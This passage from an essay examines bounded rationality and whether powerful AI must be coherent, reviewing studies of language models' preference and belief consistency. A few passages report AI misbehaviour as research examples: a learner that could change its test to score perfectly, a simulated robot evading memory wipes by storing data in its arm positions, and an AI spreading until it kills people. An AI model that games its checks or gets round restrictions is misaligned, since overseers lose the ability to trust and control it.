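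An agent could try to work out how long to think about each problem, but this takes time too. If it spent ten minutes establishing that the rough plan was better, it would net 78 instead of 88. It could avoid that loss by first checking whether the ten minutes were worthwhile, but the check would take still more time. Researchers have proposed several ways to define good decision-making without this regress.

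### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon suggested that people simplify decisions by dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. They set an "aspiration level" and take the first option that reaches it, a method that became known by his term "satisficing". In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time, she can accept the first that is high enough, without assigning a probability to every possible later offer.

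A selective search can require far less computation than an exhaustive one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. When he searched only for clearly winning positions in two such games, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

Satisficing can be the best possible policy. Suppose offers for the house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $1,250. A seller with an offer of $15,000 has an even chance that the next one will be better, and a better one would be $2,500 higher on average. Her expected gain from waiting is therefore $1,250, which equals the cost, so her best policy is to accept the first offer above $15,000. If waiting cost only $50, she should hold out for $19,000. A satisficer who chooses the wrong aspiration level can do very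 poorly.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to make a business decision computable. An analyst can simplify the problem until she can calculate the best answer, or keep more of its real features and look for an answer that is good enough. The best answer to the simplified problem may be a bad answer to the real one, even though the first method sounds more rational.

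### Bounded optimality

Satisficing tells an agent when to stop searching but doesn't provide a general standard for designing the agent. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed such a standard. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its hardware can run:

best program = argmax over l of V(l, M, E)

Here l ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and E is the set of environments the agent may face, with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l in those environments, including the effects of any delay. In a chess tournament, a program that would eventually find the perfect move scores badly because it runs out of time. Some program always meets the standard, although nobody may know which. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can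 hold an enormous but finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results.

The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a bounded-optimal agent can make individual choices that look foolish. Suppose that on one day in twenty the rough plan is worth only 30, and that recognising such days takes five minutes every day. A program that always uses the rough plan nets 88 on ordinary days and 28 on bad ones, averaging 85. A program that checks first nets 83 on ordinary days, and on bad days it finds the best plan and nets 45, averaging about 81. The first program is better overall, even though the best plan would have netted 50 on a bad day.

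Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that must read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and reads 40% of addresses correctly, a careful one takes 5 seconds and reads 70%, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. The quick procedure alone sorts 32% of letters correctly, and the careful one alone sorts 35%. Running the quick one first, then the careful one if there is time, sorts 41%. In Russell and Subramanian's own simulations, the best sequence beat the best single procedure by about 7% at around six letters a minute, with no extra computing power.

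They could prove their designs optimal only because the agents were so simple, and they acknowledged that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve when there were more programs to choose from. They also proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if a constant increase in its machine's speed or memory would let it match any rival on sufficiently complex problems. This standard separates designs that only need a somewhat better computer from those that will fall further behind as problems get harder.

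### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best procedure for a particular situation as the one, among those a brain can carry out, with the highest value of:

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

By this measure, someone who uses the rough plan is thinking well. She doesn't need to do the subtraction herself, because Lieder and Griffiths expect evolution, childhood development and learning to have given people good procedures for most everyday decisions. So a person may follow a simple habit that a researcher can explain as the solution to a difficult optimisation problem.

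Whereas Russell and Subramanian start with a machine and look for its best program, Lieder and Griffiths start with human behaviour and try to discover the procedure behind it. They propose a task and a set of mental operations that use limited resources, work out which procedure makes the best use of those resources, and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise the assumptions and try again. They present this as a research method and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

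The freedom to revise assumptions creates a risk like the one in the exploitation argument, where a suitable utility function can make any behaviour look optimal. A researcher who could assume that thinking takes any amount of mental effort could explain any mistake as rational. Measuring that effort independently makes the theory testable, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. Lieder and Griffiths report that in tasks such as judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, people gather more information before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would justify.

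### When simple rules win outright

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further, arguing that simple rules can be more accurate than complex methods even when thinking takes no time or effort. One of his rules, "take the best", judges which of two cities is larger by considering one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable. If one city is a national capital and the other isn't, the rule picks the capital and uses no other clues. Otherwise, it moves to the next clue.

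In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real data. When they set up and tested the methods on the same data, regression was right 77% of the time and take the best 75%. When they set up the methods on half of each data set and tested them on the other half, regression fell to 68% and take the best to 71%. The simple rule used an average of 2.4 clues, while regression used 7.7.

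Regression did worse on new cases because it had to estimate many weights from a few examples, so the weights partly reflected accidents of those examples. A Bayesian can reply that this is a weakness of that kind of regression, which uses its estimates without adjusting for the small sample. A method that started with sensible credences about which clues matter would rely less on a small sample, and it could switch to the simple rule whenever that rule was likely to do better. This is a good reply in principle, but someone has to supply those starting credences. The advantage of simple rules should also shrink as data become plentiful, so a powerful AI would probably benefit most from them in situations that its training rarely covered.

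### What remains of the claim about power

Someone who believes that power requires formal rationality can welcome most of these results. A bounded-optimal program is by definition the one with the highest expected utility, so Russell and Subramanian still maximise expected utility, but over programs instead of actions. If developers repeatedly train systems on limited hardware and keep the ones that do best, they will push those systems towards bounded optimality. On this view the old claim was nearly right and only needed to account for the computation that thinking requires.

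The opposing view is that this changes the claim too much to count as a defence. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem and say that an agent need not represent it. The best letter-sorting program might be a fixed list of procedures, with no part that weighs utilities. An agent that uses different shortcuts for different problems may also make inconsistent choices. To predict them, an observer would need to know the agent's hardware and the problems it usually faces, which the axioms of expected utility leave out.

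The second view seems right about the first two of the five claims, which concern the machine's behaviour and internal workings. Even if a program is the best available for its hardware, its choices may not be consistent and its parts may not calculate probabilities. The first view still gives a reason to expect powerful systems to use their resources efficiently. That expectation is useful, but much less specific than a prediction that they will maximise expected utility in each choice.

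*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that obeying the axioms may not be worth the computation it takes, even if the exploitation argument is otherwise sound. It cites a 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara that an agent can quickly compute choices that satisfy the axioms for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others. With those, the agent has to accept either some inconsistency or choices that may not come close to maximising its original utility function.

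One of their examples illustrates the dilemma. A planner prefers road networks that allow a round trip through every city for less than a certain cost. Checking whether a network qualifies means solving the travelling salesperson problem, which is another NP-hard problem. She could estimate the cheapest trip with a rule of thumb, which would usually serve her goal but might sometimes rank networks inconsistently. Or she could rank networks by their total length of road, which would be consistent but wouldn't measure what she cares about. If she wants good round trips, the inconsistent method may well be better.

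The result has limits, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly acknowledge. It would lose its force if the hard puzzles turned out to have fast solutions, or if AIs had enough computing power for every problem that mattered to them. Limited computation could also favour consistency. If complicated utility functions take too much computation to maximise, training might produce AIs with simple ones, which they could maximise consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying AI systems as users of limited resources, an approach they consider neglected, and this possibility would be worth studying in that way.

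### Whether AIs would make themselves more rational

An AI might start with many shortcuts and flaws and then remove them. The machine learning researcher David Krueger named this idea "convergent rationality" in a 2019 essay, *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. He thought Omohundro's argument for self-improvement assumed an AI that was already fairly rational, and he doubted that every AI would become that rational.

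Krueger's example is a program that learns to classify data as accurately as possible. Some errors are usually unavoidable, because the data don't contain enough information. If the program could change the test so that every item belonged to the same class, it could score 100%. An agent that cared about its accuracy score would do this, but in his experience ordinary learning programs don't, even when they can. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that, with enough capacity and pressure to improve, such a program would start changing the test.

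Krueger suspected that this was wrong. He compared self-improvement to counting. Someone who keeps adding one to a whole number never reaches infinity, and an agent that keeps making improvements it can recognise might likewise never reach certain kinds of rationality unless it started with them.

A commenter on the essay described an otherwise rational agent that is completely certain that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. The commenter expected this agent to build a successor without the flaw, because it would see no need to build in a belief that any intelligent agent could work out for itself. That is plausible if the agent never checks the successor's arithmetic. If it does check, it will find that the successor calculates that 51 is divisible by 3, conclude that the successor is defective, and change it to believe that 51 is prime. More generally, an agent can correct mistakes that its own standards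 reveal, but it may never correct a mistake in those standards, however many revisions it makes.

Decision theory provides a less artificial case. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem next week has a reason to turn itself now into an agent that takes one box, because the change will cause the predictor to fill the closed box. If the predictor made its forecast yesterday, the agent has no such reason, because it can no longer affect the forecast. So it will adopt the rival theory only for predictions that haven't been made yet. Krueger cites a similar point as evidence both for and against convergence, because the agent wants to change but can't change completely.

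Other forces could take an AI past the point where self-improvement stops. Krueger mentioned random changes followed by something like natural selection, which could happen without the AI approving of the result. He also broadly agreed that training a model on a sufficiently complex task could produce an agent-like process inside it, because such a process might be the simplest solution. Deliberate restrictions may also fail. Another commenter recalled a simulated robot that had its memory wiped at intervals and learned to store information in the position of its arms.

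One commenter replied that people will build goal-directed AIs even if the convergent rationality thesis is false, because such systems are useful. Another thought that even a 1% chance of the thesis being true should worry developers whose safety plans depend on its being false. Krueger agreed that nobody should treat the likelier answer as certain, but he preferred to reduce risk as fast as possible rather than look only for solutions that inspire high confidence. That could include making an imperfect method safer.

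Krueger also warned that limits on rationality would not make AI safe. A system could be extremely well adapted to conditions on Earth and spread until it wiped people out, without planning or having anything like a world model. Viruses already do great harm without either. The system could do this even if it weren't powerful in the sense of achieving goals across many different environments. Krueger's other example is an AI like a superintelligent human, with many cognitive biases but still capable enough to outcompete people thoroughly.

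## How consistent today's most capable models are

The language models of 2026 are capable enough for researchers to check whether real systems can be both very able and biased in many ways, as Krueger imagined. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a model from March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

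Progress on unfamiliar problems has been faster still. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score. It gave GPT-4 about 126 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*) and Astra 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026).

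If power requires coherence, today's most capable models should have largely consistent preferences and beliefs, and models should have become more consistent as they became more capable. Most of the detailed studies used earlier or smaller models, so they are better evidence about this trend than about Astra.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence that coherence grows comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models from 2023 and 2024 and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

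A model's answers to the same question often differ, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as varying from one answer to the next, around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances to make these predictions match the model's answers as closely as possible. If the match is close, one utility function can summarise the model's choices.

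The match improved as models became larger. For the largest models, the probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular fell below 1%. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a party's victory in an election with victories by particular candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

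These results support the claim that more capable models tend to be more coherent, but they don't show that capability requires coherence. Larger models have usually also had more data and more careful training, either of which could make their answers more consistent. A low rate of circular preferences also doesn't make a model immune to money pumps, because a trader needs only one cycle to exploit. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1% would leave about 200,000 cycles.

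### Wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives. They reported that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran part of the experiment got a ratio of about 6 to 1 with the original wording. When each option also stated who would die if the model chose it, the ratio fell to 1.7 to 1.

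The critic argued that the models treated the options as two pieces of news and picked the better one. News that an American has survived malaria is partly bad news, because it suggests an outbreak in a country that rarely has the disease. A sensible person could prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing Americans less. The study's lead author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and agreed that the paper should have made this clearer. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function, since letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

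The original study did check the effect of wording by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request and changing the labels. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions. But none of the versions specified what would happen to the people the model didn't choose, so the results don't contradict the criticism. The utilities appear to be stable under superficial changes but not under changes that affect how a model understands the question.

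The order of the options is a separate problem, because on some questions a model picks "A" whichever outcome has that label. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, which the fitted utilities represent as near-indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking "A" is how models express indifference when they have to choose. That is plausible, but it could equally be how they express a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Slightly improving one option, like adding a dollar to the egg, would help distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. The study measures completeness partly by how firmly models choose, so it doesn't establish whether their preferences are complete in the sense relevant to Thornley's argument.

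### Several rankings in one model

Random variation around a single ranking can make a consistent chooser look inconsistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such variation explains models' inconsistencies. They used seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, all much weaker than frontier models. Each model compared every pair within four sets: 50 jokes (which is funnier), 50 people whom a runaway car might hit (whom to sacrifice), 50 American cities (which is larger) and 50 radioactive isotopes (which has the longer half-life). The researchers used four wordings of the questions and presented the options in both orders, with random labels.

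Suppose a model picks the first of three jokes over the second 70% of the time, and the second over the third 80% of the time. If these answers came from a single ranking with equal noise for every joke, the model should pick the first over the third at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too badly and too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

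*Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, and unequal noise alone can break the 80% rule, so the test doesn't quite refute the paper's approach. But unequal noise can't produce a complete cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, much as Alice, Bob and Carol each vote consistently while their board's majority preferences form a cycle. They estimated how many rankings it took to explain each model's answers, giving less weight to rankings the model seldom used. For the runaway car, the estimates ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with about 2.6 for human answers. For jokes, the estimate for Gemma 4 31B was about 3, so a model can be consistent on one subject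 and not on another.

The researchers suggest that models absorb incompatible values from the millions of people who wrote their training text and the annotators who rated their answers. This may be right about the car, but OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for city populations, where values play no part. Patchy knowledge is a likelier explanation there, and it may contribute to the other results too. The method was also less reliable with five rankings when the researchers tested it on artificial data.

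A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what someone wanted and asked for amounts in dollars. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for one flight and $400 for another, and both cost $300. If asked how much more the better flight could cost before the traveller stopped preferring it, the model should answer $100. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, no set of dollar values fitted the models' average answers. The largest disagreements were between answers about the most someone would pay and answers about how much a price could rise. These were estimates of another person's preferences, so they don't reveal the models' own goals, but an AI agent that shops for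 someone would act on such estimates.

### From answers to actions

The model's answers to these questions have no consequences for it or for anything it might care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences that models express in questionnaires affect how well the models work. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on four subjects, including countries and public policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

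They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promise. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time with ties excluded, which is indistinguishable from chance.

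The models could have written better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when they were simply told to try hard. When winning would fund something generally harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. But the models' own rankings of outcomes made no detectable difference to how often their entries won.

A defender of the utility-function view can offer two explanations. A model trained to help its user might do equally good work whatever the prize, or it might not believe the prize is real. In either case the model could have consistent goals, but not the ones the questionnaire measured. Predicting what a model will do as an agent therefore requires evidence from its actions.

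Such evidence is difficult to interpret because any behaviour fits some utility function, as in the example of the twitching robot. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to avoid this problem by comparing two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a policy at random, and the second is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that nearly maximises it. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is to have been produced the second way. Rewards depend only on states and single steps, which excludes the utility function over whole histories that made the robot a perfect maximiser. Xu and Rivera tested the measure in artificial worlds with ten states and adapted it to Llama-2-7B, a small language model. They acknowledge that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in realistic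 settings.

Consistency also doesn't determine which decision theory a model follows. A model that always takes one box in Newcomb's problem can be as consistent as one that always takes both. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) asked models from several developers about such cases. Some questions had undisputed answers, and decision theorists disagree about the others. Models that answered more of the undisputed questions correctly tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones, and a model's leaning was consistent across types of question. Those models are now old, and their answers, like the answers about prizes, may not predict what they would do.

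### Probabilities that should add up

Beliefs are easier to test than preferences, because probability theory determines how the answers to related questions must fit together. In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's probability estimates broke these rules systematically, in much the same pattern as people's (described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025).

Newer models still break the rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gives to an event and its opposite add up to 1. The violation was 0.293 for the probabilities the model gave to the first token of its answer, and 0.122 for those it stated when asked. Jev, a model that returns probabilities along with its decisions, did better at 0.064, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options that covered every case added up to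 0.14 more than 1.

The gap between the two figures for Qwen shows that the result depends on what we count as the model's belief. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for probabilities in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. The probabilities they recovered were more coherent than the ones in the models' answers. Some of that coherence came from the method, which imposed the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The recovered probabilities were also close to the true ones, which is better evidence than their coherence and suggests that models can contain more accurate information about chances than their answers convey.

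Perfect coherence is too strict a standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether estimates of models' conditional beliefs meet four conditions to within one part in a hundred million. No more than 0.206% of cases passed for any combination of model and subject. A careful human forecaster would surely fail too, so it is more useful to measure how far a model is from coherence.

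*Latent Coherence* (2026) measures how consistent seven frontier models are, using the law of total probability. If the walker with the umbrella expects dark clouds on 35% of mornings, with a 0.6 chance of rain when she sees them and about 0.14 when she doesn't, her overall credence in rain must be the weighted average, 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.14, or about 0.3. Coherence on questions of this kind varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain questions, was unrelated to how long a model reasoned, and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

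That last result gives developers a practical reason to care about coherence. If incoherent answers are more often wrong, training a model to be accurate should also make it more coherent. Developers could also train for coherence directly. *Beyond Calibration* points out that the checks take few resources and don't require anyone to know the right answers. But a model trained this way might pass the tests without becoming more coherent elsewhere, and its score would then be poor evidence that models become more coherent as they become more powerful.

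### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares language models of different sizes before developers have trained them to act as assistants. The larger and more capable models updated their credences more consistently with Bayes' rule. But in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models in a range of scenarios and found that the models generally violated the rule. The researchers checked both whether a model's updates fitted its own stated beliefs and whether it could reach the correct answer to a problem with a known solution. Both results can be true if models have been getting closer to the rule but do not yet follow it.

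A related test, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer, is whether a model's beliefs change in a predictable direction. Before the walker looks at the sky, she knows that her credence in rain will rise to 0.6 or fall to about 0.14, but the average of these, weighted by their chances, is the 0.3 she already has. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If she could predict that she would become more confident on average, she should be more confident now. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated the property in simple artificial problems. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures violations by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. If reasoning reliably makes a model surer of whatever it already thought, the model is entrenching its opinion instead of learning from the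 evidence.

In experiments, small networks tracked an ideal observer's credences almost perfectly. Language models may be less consistent because they are trained on a different task. They first learn to predict what people write, and people write down many incoherent judgements. A perfect predictor of human text would reproduce those judgements, so a model could have coherent beliefs about the text and still give incoherent answers about the weather. GPT-4's errors resemble human ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Later training can push a model towards better answers, but only on questions where developers reward them.

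### How models fail on long tasks

An agent's errors can be consistent, as when it steadily pursues the wrong goal, or they can point in a different direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

If the right answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

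Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared the shorter and longer halves of the attempts at each question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

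Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had less error-incoherence on easy questions but more on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisier. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

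Averaging several answers reduces inconsistency. With o4-mini, variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs working on complex tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

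There are reasons to be cautious about this forecast. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the share rises from 20% to 50%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. The tasks also had clear targets that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues say that bias could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, the case that most worries people who fear misaligned goals.

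The models in the study were also much less capable than those of late 2026. If any uncorrected slip ruins a 1,000-step task, a model can finish it half the time only if it makes such a slip on no more than about one step in 1,400. A slip is less likely to ruin a real task, but a model that completes 16-hour tasks must either make few serious mistakes or notice and repair most of them. This kind of consistency, keeping to one aim until a task is finished, seems close to a requirement for power. The axioms require much more, including that a model have no circular preferences among tasks.

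### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect AI's abilities to be uneven. Human abilities come in familiar combinations, so someone who can prove a difficult theorem can usually also count the chairs in a room. An AI may instead have what they call strange intelligence: it may be superhuman in one area and worse than people in another, and even in its best area it may make errors that few people would.

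They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. No one has a non-arbitrary way to weigh all those goals and environments, so they reject placing every mind on a single scale. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, since its weights depend on the choice of programming language. Epoch's index is useful for tracking progress, but it depends on which benchmarks it includes. Any graph of coherence against capability also depends on how capability is tested. Mazeika and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a test of long tasks might have ranked the models differently.

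On this view, a model's failure on an easy probability question is weak evidence against its general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a model's consistent answers about which lives to save are weak evidence that it will be consistent when it manages a budget. People have to test both abilities and consistency in the areas where they plan to rely on them.

Power may require coherence only above a level of capability that today's models haven't reached. Anyone who argues this needs to say how capable a system can become before its inconsistencies start to hold it back, and the exploitation argument doesn't establish that level.

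## Whether builders need a theory of rationality to make a powerful AI

The development of today's language models is a test of the claim that builders need an explicit theory of rationality to make an AI powerful. Developers did not program in the models' consistency or their lapses from it. They trained them and found out afterwards how the models behaved.

For decades, the claim that builders need a theory was only a forecast. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, joked that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, and added that the engineering project would have to wait for the conceptual breakthroughs. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) takes him to mean that a compact theory, like special relativity, could capture the essentials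 of human-level intelligence, and that engineers could then apply it. The paper contrasts this with the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife. On their view, the mind is a collection of separate tools, each suited to a problem our ancestors faced, and AI would have to improve one tool at a time.

### The intelligibility of intelligence

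These views differ on what Salamon and colleagues call the intelligibility of intelligence. Intelligence is intelligible in this sense if people could start from a few simple principles and derive from them a general way of thinking that runs efficiently. Efficiency matters here because AIXI follows from simple principles, but no computer can run it.

The computer is one precedent for a powerful machine that its builders understand well. Its design is fairly simple, and the same machine can run a payroll or forecast the weather. The theory of universal computing machines explains only part of this success, because it leaves out how much time and memory a task needs. People had to learn from experience that real computers are fast enough for so many tasks.

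General-purpose learning also has simple ideals. Salamon and colleagues point out that a Solomonoff-style universal predictor fits easily into 100 lines of Python, if we ignore its need for infinite computing power. They also cite a program that Hutter described in 2002. For any problem in a given class, it takes at most about five times the shortest provable running time for that class, plus a constant. The constant is so large that the program is useless in practice. These results show that simple, general methods exist, but not whether any of them runs at a reasonable speed on a real machine.

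The "no free lunch" theorems count against a purely general intelligence. Suppose someone has seen whether a lamp was on or off on each of three mornings and must forecast the fourth. Of the 16 possible four-day records, exactly two match what she has seen, one ending with the lamp on and one with it off. Averaged over all 16, every forecasting rule is right half the time, including a rule that always bets against the pattern. A learner can do better than chance only if its guesses suit the world it is in. Salamon and colleagues conclude that if one kind of intelligence helps with many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity. Even so, there may be physical processes that nobody can predict before they finish.

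Brain size provides another kind of evidence. If intelligence follows from a few principles, evolution should be able to make a smarter animal by adding more of the same brain tissue. More tissue alone shouldn't help if intelligence consists of special tricks, just as copying the first half of a phone book doesn't produce the second. Salamon and colleagues cite studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bigger brain could also hold more tricks.

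Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve from such an animal. But nervous systems themselves may have been a rare accident. Our own existence tells us little about how rare, because any creature able to ask the question lives on a planet where nervous systems evolved.

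The remaining evidence is mixed. People see and navigate very well but struggle with long mental arithmetic, and they seem to handle new problems by reusing old abilities, such as when they picture an abstract idea. Specific abilities may therefore be easier to evolve than a general one, although enough of them together can come close to generality. Human communities became more capable through both general inventions, such as the scientific method, and specific ones, such as potato farming and plastics. By 2010, AI had benefited from Bayesian networks, which apply to any subject, and from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

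Salamon and colleagues say only that this evidence, which they call extremely preliminary, "weakly" suggests AI design may be relatively intelligible. They cared about the answer because they thought many forecasts depended on it. The more intelligible intelligence is, the more they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. If intelligence is easy to understand, they expected AIs to have a large advantage over people in designing better AIs, so progress beyond the human level might be sudden. They also expected neuroscientists to help engineers build brain-inspired AI before anyone could copy a whole brain into a computer. People might also design AIs transparent enough to prove safe. If intelligence is hard to understand, they expected gradual progress and black boxes too complicated for proofs or advance control.

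By late 2026, AI had mostly developed in the way Salamon and colleagues expected if intelligence is hard to understand. Capability rose over several years as developers added computing power, and the systems are largely black boxes. But developers used much the same training method for English prose, computer code and images, rather than collecting special tricks for each subject. Salamon and colleagues associated that kind of generality with a simple theory. Their scale combined two properties, a simple recipe and an understandable result, but deep learning has a fairly simple recipe and a result that nobody fully understands.

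### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018, Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the more optimistic view a new name, "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute that followed, quotes his definition of it as a mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum more than fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. A 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 units whatever it is made of, and physicists can prove theorems about what happens when it hits another ball. An organism's fitness is, roughly, its expected success in leaving descendants. Biologists can't write a simple equation for it, because the value of a trait such as thick fur depends on the climate, the predators and the animal's other traits.

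Ngo doubted that intelligence could be formalised as easily as momentum, because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation so far. He didn't think people's ability to cope with situations evolution never prepared them for showed otherwise, since an animal can also thrive in a new habitat without its fitness becoming any easier to formalise. He thought the realist mindset made several other ideas seem natural, including that there is an ideal decision theory and that contradictory preferences are very bad even for someone who is never money-pumped.

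Some critics accepted much of this but denied that it mattered. Demski thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum. But he argued that biologists still need the theory of evolution because it explains similarities across species, even though nobody can calculate a given animal's fitness from scratch. He expected a theory of agents to be useful in a similar way.

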